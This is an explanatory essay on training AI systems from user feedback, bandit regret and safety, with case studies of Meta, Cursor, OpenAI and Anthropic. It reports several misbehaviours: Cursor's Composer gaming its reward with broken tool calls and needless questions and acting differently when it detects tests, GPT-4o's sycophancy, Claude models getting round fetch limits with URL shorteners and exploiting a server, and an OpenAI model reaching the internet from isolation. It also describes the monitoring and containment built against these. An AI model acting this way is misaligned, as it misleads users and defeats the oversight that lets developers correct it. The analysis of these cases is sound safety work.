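Meta has tested training on approval with users of its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They used its predictions as one of three rewards for a 70-billion-parameter model, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

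| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still writing. About one response in 1,000 received a heart before the change. At these rates, the highest weight would add about 280 hearts and about 21,000 responses containing "bye" for every million responses.

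Hearts were also a poor measure of safety. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the prediction model gave low scores even to some justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples from its training data, but this barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety score to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on Love. Because the method adds the rewards together, a reply's predicted popularity can offset a lower safety score, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' film recommendations. The prediction model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

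*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward based on predictions of several user behaviours instead of one reaction, so developers can identify and penalize a behaviour that the model is exploiting. This could help with needless goodbyes, but a user who follows dangerous advice may behave just like a satisfied one.

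### Evidence that sycophancy starts earlier

Language models can become sycophantic before they are trained on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text, then on example answers, and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Before the preference stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

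*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's judgements, can strengthen sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), studies disagree partly because of how they measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, but this also depends on how firmly the model held the answer initially, and later training changes that firmness much more than it changes sycophancy.

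These findings are consistent with the experiments on user approval. Yang and colleagues studied standard preference datasets, which developers can select and check, while Williams and colleagues rewarded an already trained model for pleasing particular users. Zhang and colleagues also isolated the effect of validation-seekers, because the same training without them left the model almost unchanged. But removing user feedback would still leave any sycophancy the model had acquired earlier.

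### Training with a separate safety cost

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, supplies the cost signal that approval lacks. People judge separately which of two replies is more helpful and which is more harmful, and each set of judgements trains its own scoring model. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* explains, the language model then learns to maximize the average of

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

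The method adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, so developers don't have to choose it in advance. However, the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts and replies, so low-cost replies can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second reply is unsafe. In one of their experiments, a model met the average limit while nearly half of its replies were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

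The same thing could happen with Williams and colleagues' 2% of vulnerable users. Suppose a safe reply costs −1 and a harmful one costs 5. If the model harms every vulnerable user and nobody else, the average cost is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 5 = −0.88, well within a limit of zero. Peng and colleagues count negative costs as zero, so that safe replies can no longer offset harmful ones. The average is then 0.1, which is over the limit, so training keeps penalizing the harmful replies. This reduced the number of unsafe replies in their experiments. But like any penalty, it works only after the model has written a harmful reply and the cost model has recognized it.

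The safety test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses prompts set aside from training. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep using the old model. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trial runs produced an unsafe model, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

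The guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. In the example with 2% vulnerable users, the model's average cost would easily pass the test. If a companion service then used the same model and 20% of its users were vulnerable, the average cost would rise to 0.2, above the limit.

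## Deployed systems that learn from their users

The software company Cursor updates one of its coding models from users' reactions at least once every two hours, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up ratings to train ChatGPT. In their accounts of this work, neither company cites a regret bound as a reason to think it is safe. They rely mainly on tests before release, monitoring and rollback afterwards, and users' ability to reject bad suggestions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also cut models off from the live internet during training or testing, which prevents many harmful actions.

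### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains this model on its users' choices.

The problem closely resembles a contextual bandit. The context is the programmer's code, the arms are the possible suggestions and the option of showing nothing, and Cursor observes only the reaction to the suggestion it showed. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

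0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model should show the first but not the second. Cursor can set any other threshold q by using rewards of 1 − q for acceptance and −q for rejection. Its actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

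Cursor trains the model with a *policy gradient* method, which works in a loop:

1. The current model serves users and varies its behaviour at random.
2. Cursor records which suggestions users accept and which they reject.
3. A training step makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalized behaviour less likely.
4. Cursor releases the new version and returns to step 1.

The calculation in step 3 is correct only for data from the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each version to users before improving it further. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the system handles 25 to 33 million requests. If all users receive the new version, a fault that affects one request in a million will occur about 25 to 33 times before the next update.

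The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one. The number of accepted suggestions would stay almost the same, while rejected ones would fall by about 30%.

Showing no suggestion is a safe starting point because it cannot damage anyone's code. Like a refusal, though, it provides no data on how the programmer would have reacted to a suggestion. If the model almost stops making suggestions in some situation, it gets hardly any data there to correct a mistake.

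The programmer provides a second protection by reviewing each suggestion before it takes effect. This works for errors the programmer can see. But if programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.35 and training will favour it, even if it contains a hidden security flaw.

### Cursor Composer

Composer, another Cursor model, can do more damage than Tab because it is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor ran Composer 2's main reinforcement learning in realistic simulated sessions, with the same tools as the released product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor adds training on real users, and argues that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

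A full cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights according to these rewards.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
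4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

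The tests in step 3 protect Composer in a way that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not mention for Tab. However, Composer may behave differently in tests than in production. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently during training than in production. Cursor also noted when it released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 that existing benchmarks do not adequately measure aspects of behaviour such as communication style.

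The tests' error rate matters more when releases are frequent. One release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. If one release in 1,000 had a serious fault that the tests missed, users would receive almost two faulty versions a year. Cursor has not published an error rate for its tests.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. The first involved *tool calls*, the instructions it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

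Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call is better, because the example is discarded and has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call is also worth −1, the honest attempt has the higher expected reward. Tab also gets a reward of 0 when it shows nothing, but there the designers wanted the model to hold back.

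In the second exploit, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward.

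In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty for failure by leaving work undone, which carried no penalty. The second exploit resembles what a mentor algorithm is meant to do. A penalty for each question, as in Su and colleagues' method, would discourage needless questions, but a high enough penalty could also stop Composer from asking before it runs a command that deletes a user's data. Cursor could require the user's approval for such commands, whatever the reward for asking.

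### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real users gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a weakness. But they argue that such exploits are also more likely to be noticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will complain. Cursor can then use those complaints as bug reports to improve the training.

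This is convincing for the two exploits they describe. A programmer quickly notices when an agent makes broken tool calls or asks questions instead of editing code, and loses only some time.

It is less convincing for harm that users do not notice. Suppose Composer writes a login page with a flaw that lets attackers in. The page works, so the programmer keeps the code and has no reason to complain. By the two measures of user satisfaction in the A/B test, this is a success. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an attacker might find the flaw months later. Users' reactions could even make matters worse, because if Composer can save effort with a shortcut that fails visibly or one that fails invisibly, complaints will discourage only the visible one.

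Jackson and colleagues state that their argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. Programmers want secure code, but the reward can reflect this only if somebody detects the flaws. Security scanners and expert reviews could supply a separate cost signal, at least for the kinds of flaw they recognize.

Harm that users notice immediately can also be irreversible. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, the company will report it and Cursor can change the reward within hours, but only after the learner has already played the harmful arm.

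Two of Cursor's plans may make this harder. The first is for agents to take on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Users' feedback will be clearer because they will judge finished work, but the agent will take more actions before anyone reacts. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. As in the experiments with simulated vulnerable users, a model that adapts to each group could learn to behave harmfully towards one group with little effect on the overall averages.

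### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can release a harmful change that its users like, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

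OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically and had released five major updates in about a year. The model was not a bandit algorithm and did not learn while in use. Each update used reinforcement learning with a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including ones to the model's memory of users, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 lower than an honest one, and two changes each add 0.15 in favour of flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 0.05 ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead.

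The update then passed through several kinds of checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm caused by malicious users | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Trials by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |

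OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test provided little independent evidence that the update was safe. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between versions and patterns of use. The update's training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so a good result showed that the training had worked. If the old and new versions are two arms and approval is the reward, the test correctly identified the more popular arm, and a bandit algorithm with an excellent regret bound would have chosen the same one.

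The testers' doubts were better evidence because they didn't depend on approval. Periodic retraining gave OpenAI time to consider them, whereas updating the system after every conversation would not have. The company still gave more weight to the measurements.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

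Rolling back a harmful model limits how long users are exposed to it but cannot undo harm already done. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them used the new version and it led one in a million to make a disastrous decision, it would have harmed 500 people before the rollback was complete. The company's usual measurements might not have recorded any of these cases.

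Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even if the A/B results look good. These tests are useful, but they don't help with harms that are still unknown. The company also planned to offer early versions to volunteers and to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in training. Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal than a quick thumbs-up, since people may come to regret advice they liked at first. But it is still a form of approval, and a user who grows dependent on a flattering assistant may stay satisfied for years.

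### Cutting off the live internet

Models also try out actions during training and testing, before any customer uses them. A model with access to the live internet at that stage can affect people who never agreed to take part. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several such cases. For example, Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

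Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). OpenAI made a similar change to how it trains its most advanced models after a series of incidents (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). These models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

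In bandit terms, the companies deleted arms. Unlike the developers in earlier examples of deletion, they didn't need to know which arms were harmful, because they removed every action that would reach a real form, server or website. This also works for harms that nobody has thought of, provided that the harm requires a connection to the outside world.

Deleting a whole class of actions also removes the harmless ones. A model can read a stored web page, but it can't learn from the page what submitting a form to the real site would have done.

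Deleting an arm is also less reliable in a computer system than in a proof, where the algorithm can never choose a deleted arm again. Anthropic found that Claude used URL shorteners, which create alternative addresses for web pages, to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In a more serious failure in September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it.

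A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes that incident and OpenAI's response. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI now isolates frontier training behind three separate barriers and repeatedly has its strongest models try to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop probably matters more than the speed of the central control, since most of the delay in September came after a person had begun to review the case.

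OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The protections change from one stage to the next, as 日本時事新聞 reports:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations |

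*Alignment* here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet consider alignment reliable enough to prevent harm by itself during research. The company relies on alignment more heavily later, when models can use the internet and the company's own code. Models must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage.

The isolation therefore ends before the model reaches the public. A company that wanted a released system to keep learning from its users could apply the same idea more narrowly, for instance by giving any version that is still experimenting no tools for sending payments or deleting files. OpenAI uses a milder measure for employees who work with its coding agent, Codex. They must generally use Auto-Review, a feature that checks the agent's actions and refers potentially dangerous ones to the user. This resembles asking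 a mentor, except that the user sees only the actions that Auto-Review identifies as dangerous.

### What the companies offer instead of a proof

None of these accounts uses a regret bound to argue that a system is safe, and none gives a failure probability like the δ in the proofs. The one theorem Cursor cites for Tab, the policy gradient theorem, shows how to estimate, from users' reactions, which small change to the model would raise its average reward. It does not limit the total reward lost during learning or the harm that any single suggestion might do.

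In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for a system that learns from its users could include a regret bound to show that the system will learn efficiently. It would need separate evidence, such as tests of the barriers around the system, to show that the system cannot take prohibited actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

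All this evidence comes from what the companies chose to publish or tell reporters. Cursor's articles also advertise its products, and they describe exploits that the company found and fixed. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after withdrawing it. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, but an internal safety group settles disagreements. The companies may have had failures that they haven't disclosed, and they may have worked out regret bounds without publishing them.

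## What research ethics and regulators require of experiments on people

Regret adds up losses across all users. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reply that kills a user adds at most 1 to the regret, as much as ten users who each lose 0.1. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research on people, instead states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant.

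There is still a case for judging by the total. In the earlier example of two treatments, UCB gives the worse one to fewer than 2,800 of a million patients on average. A patient who didn't know their place in the queue would have less than a 0.28% chance of being one of them, and might well accept this in return for treatment informed by other patients' results. But nobody has asked the patients, and the first ones take more of the risk and benefit least from earlier results, because the learner explores most at the beginning.

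### Equipoise, consent and monitoring

Doctors have a duty to give each patient the best available care, which seems to conflict with assigning treatments at random. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial is acceptable under *clinical equipoise*, meaning that experts disagree about which treatment is better and the trial could settle the question. An individual doctor may still have a preference. Freedman thought it unworkable to require every doctor to be perfectly undecided, since a few early results would lead them to favor one treatment.

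UCB often picks an arm with a worse record than the others, as it did with the playful style. Clinical equipoise can allow this as long as the results so far would not settle the disagreement among experts. But equipoise also limits which arms may enter the trial, and a bandit algorithm has no equivalent check. A trial could not include a style in which the assistant talks patients out of treatment they need, however uncertain its approval rate, because no competent doctor believes that this benefits patients.

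Equipoise doesn't fit every trial, since healthy volunteers who test a new drug would be medically better off not taking part. In *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003), Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected that the concept is based on confusing research with treatment. They argued that researchers should instead make sure a trial is scientifically valuable, keep its risks proportionate and avoid exploiting its participants.

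Participants must also give *informed consent*. Researchers explain the purpose, risks and alternatives, and participants agree freely and may leave at any time. An ordinary bandit algorithm can assign any arm to any user, but developers can add consent by restricting untested arms to users who have agreed and giving everyone else the safe start. Researchers can't warn participants about a specific harm that nobody has identified, but they can say that unknown harms are possible.

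Many large trials also have a monitoring board of outsiders, who examine the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping. In 1989, the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. Doctors had been prescribing these drugs to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, believing that a steadier rhythm would prevent sudden death. Echt and colleagues (1991) counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

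The drugs steadied the heartbeat, and the trial had enrolled patients whose heart rhythm responded to them. A bandit algorithm that used a steady rhythm as its reward would have given the drugs to nearly everyone, with low regret. The trial's board protected patients because it looked at deaths. A bandit model has no observer who can end the run for a reason outside the algorithm's own reward and cost.

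### Raising a dose step by step

First trials of cancer drugs often use the *3+3 rule* to find the highest tolerable dose. Researchers draw up a list of increasing doses, starting with one that animal tests suggest is safe, and proceed as follows:

1. Give the lowest dose to three patients and wait, usually for several weeks, for serious side effects.
2. If nobody has one, give the next dose to three new patients.
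3. If one patient has one, give the same dose to three more. Move up only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have one, stop raising the dose. Return to the dose below and treat patients there until six have received it. If at most one of the six has a serious side effect, recommend that dose.

This resembles a bandit algorithm with a safe start. The researchers extend the range of permitted doses as results come in, and they assume that a higher dose is at least as harmful as a lower one. But they require far less evidence than the proofs do. Even if none of three patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. A dangerous dose can therefore pass:

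| True rate of serious side effects | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The 3+3 rule isn't a hard constraint either. The trial continues until at least two patients at one dose have had serious side effects, unless it reaches the highest planned dose first. This can be acceptable for people with advanced cancer who have few other options and whose doctors are watching for side effects. People asking an assistant for advice are in a very different position.

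Small groups don't help much if everyone in a group receives the drug at nearly the same time. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, and two others received a placebo. Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. Suntharalingam and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, reported that all six who received the drug had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes of their dose and that several of their organs then failed, but that all of them survived.

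An expert group appointed by the British government then recommended *staggered dosing*, in which researchers give a new drug to one person and observe them long enough to detect a harmful reaction before treating the next. With a gap of two hours between doses, only one man would have been injured.

Staggering the doses would have helped the later volunteers, even though the starting dose was wrongly assumed to be safe. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) traced the disaster to immune cells that carry the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys. In the terms of the proofs, the similarity assumption was false, so no choice of δ could have protected the first volunteer.

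Most bandit proofs assume that the learner sees each result before it chooses the next arm, which amounts to staggered dosing. Deployed systems often lack this protection. Cursor's Tab handles at least 25 million requests between updates. A company could release each version to one user and then to gradually larger groups, but this works best for harms that are common and quick to appear. An injury that affects one user in 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of affecting the first user, and if it takes months to appear, the company would have to wait months at each step to detect it.

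### Who bears the cost of exploration

Software companies have long experimented on their users. Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), examined systems that run such experiments autonomously. They considered the ethical questions urgent because the systems could affect services that many people depend on, such as transport. Some of the same researchers wrote on a related Microsoft project page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, that there had been very little debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments affect individuals and communities.

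Minimizing total regret can put the whole burden of testing on people who already have worse options. Suppose an untested treatment cures 40% of patients. Group 1's best alternative cures 50%, while group 2 can take a different drug that cures 70%. Over a million rounds, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 690 tests to establish that the untested treatment is worse than group 1's alternative, but only about 70 for group 2's. If the treatment works equally well in both groups, the 690 tests in group 1 also show that it is worse than group 2's drug, so an algorithm that minimizes total regret will run all the tests in group 1. Group 1 gains nothing from sharing its data with group 2, which benefits from the results without taking part.

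Baek and Farias (2021) proved in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that algorithms with the lowest regret can be arbitrarily unfair in this way. They used bargaining theory to divide the burden and showed that this increases total regret by only a limited amount. In the example, moving 70 tests to group 2 would reduce expected cures by 14, because each test there loses 0.3 expected cures instead of 0.1.

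### A guarantee for each user

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) proposes a guarantee that protects each user separately. Given all the system knows, each user's expected reward must be at least that of the *default arm*, the one users would choose without the system. This is weaker than the duty of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer, who must use everything they know in the client's interest. A bandit algorithm held to that duty would always pick the arm that currently looks best, and it would rarely learn anything.

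In their example, three arms have fixed but unknown rewards, with expected values of 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets the default arm, which turns out to give 8. The system may now try the second arm, since its expected reward is 10. It may not recommend the third arm alone, but it can offer a lottery with a 60% chance of the second arm and a 40% chance of the third, because the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, the same as the default arm's reward.

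If the default arm had given 12, the system could never have tried either of the others. The second arm's reward was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20, so it had a 38% chance of exceeding 12. Protecting the one user who would have tried that arm would deny all later users the chance of a higher reward.

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar condition to arms whose rewards can be negative. Every user's expected reward must be at least zero, the reward of a known safe arm. The condition holds in every round, with no failure probability δ, but it depends on correct prior probabilities for the rewards. If one arm has an expected reward of 2 and another has −1, the system can choose the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The expected reward is then zero, although the user will probably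 receive an arm that the system expects to be worse than the safe one.

As with the earlier limits on a mixture's expected cost, the user may still receive a very harmful arm. If one arm is known to give a reward of 2 and an untested arm has an expected reward of −1,000, the system can give each user about a 0.2% chance of the untested arm. The condition therefore rules out sacrificing one user for another only as judged before the arm is drawn.

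*Fiduciary Bandits* also includes a stricter version that forbids the system from recommending any single arm it expects to be worse than the default. This would exclude the arm with an expected reward of −1,000, but would still allow an arm that usually helps a lot and very occasionally kills, if its expected reward is high enough. Bahar and colleagues name health care and banking as fields where it may be impossible to relax the full fiduciary standard.

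### The harm of refusing to experiment

Refusing to experiment can also harm people, because the usual practice may be untested. Before the heart trial, doctors were already prescribing drugs that more than doubled the death rate among the trial's patients. If 100,000 similar patients had kept taking them for ten months, the trial's average, about 4,800 more would have died than on a placebo. No monitoring board would have been watching these patients, because they would not have been part of an experiment.

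*Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, many of whom considered it less appropriate to compare two policies in a randomized test than to impose either one on everybody. Yet a company that gives all its users an untested update exposes more people to any harm than a randomized test would, and has no comparison group to reveal that harm.

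This is a good argument for careful comparisons when the default might be harmful. An assistant that refuses every medical question may leave some users without help they need, and its developers can't discover this by leaving it unchanged. But the comparison has to measure the relevant harm. OpenAI's test before the GPT-4o update measured what users liked, and the more sycophantic version scored better. The argument is also weak when a safe reply already serves users well.

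### European rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. Under the European Commission's text, a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must be designed to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

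A system that rarely shortlists older applicants will get little data that could show it was wrong about them. UCB's exploration could help, but a regret bound would still be poor evidence of compliance. If managers give older employees unfairly low ratings and the system uses those ratings as its reward, it can learn the managers' bias with very low regret.

Providers must also declare their system's accuracy and keep its performance consistent. If every arm misjudges 30% of applicants, the system can have no regret and still be wrong 30% of the time. It is harder to determine how robust a system must be. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

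The European Commission's text of *Article 43* governs the *conformity assessment*, a check that a system meets the requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

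The exception can cover learning from users' feedback, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a European research centre. CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad definition leaves more room for later learning but requires the provider to assess more possible changes at the start.

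A change within the agreed limits can still cause harm elsewhere. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to score patients' risk before an operation. An update covered by the plan makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But another company's system uses the same scores to decide how easily to raise an alarm after the operation, and that system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A regret bound for the first system would not cover the second.

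The requirements in Article 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product laws, such as those on medical devices. Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it can have little effect before the new dates because the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements were also postponed. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only after a significant change in their design.

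In the EU, AI-based medical devices are subject to both medical device law and the AI Act. It is unclear how the two apply together to devices that keep learning, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's requirements.

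*Article 61* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers who test a high-risk system in real-world conditions to get participants' informed consent beforehand. But the rules on such tests apply to systems that are not yet on the market, so they don't require consent from people whose reactions train a system after its release. CERRE finds no equivalent route for testing general-purpose models, and considers it unsettled how the Act applies when companies test new versions on some of their users.

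A general-purpose assistant is usually not classified as high-risk and has no conformity assessment. If it learned from its users, its changes could not be compared with any agreed limits.

### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. If the agency authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application each time. These plans may be especially useful for devices that evolve over time, according to *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Ropes & Gray, 2024). *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025.

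In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a device warns nurses when a patient's condition worsens, and the manufacturer wants it to learn the best alarm threshold. The plan could name 21 possible thresholds, report how many emergencies each missed in earlier tests, and explain how the manufacturer will check the device after every change. A bandit algorithm could then choose among the thresholds that passed.

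A regret bound could support the choice of algorithm, but the manufacturer would still need the test results to show that the thresholds are safe. If the device later used a threshold outside the list, the regret bound might still hold, but the plan the FDA had reviewed would not cover the change.
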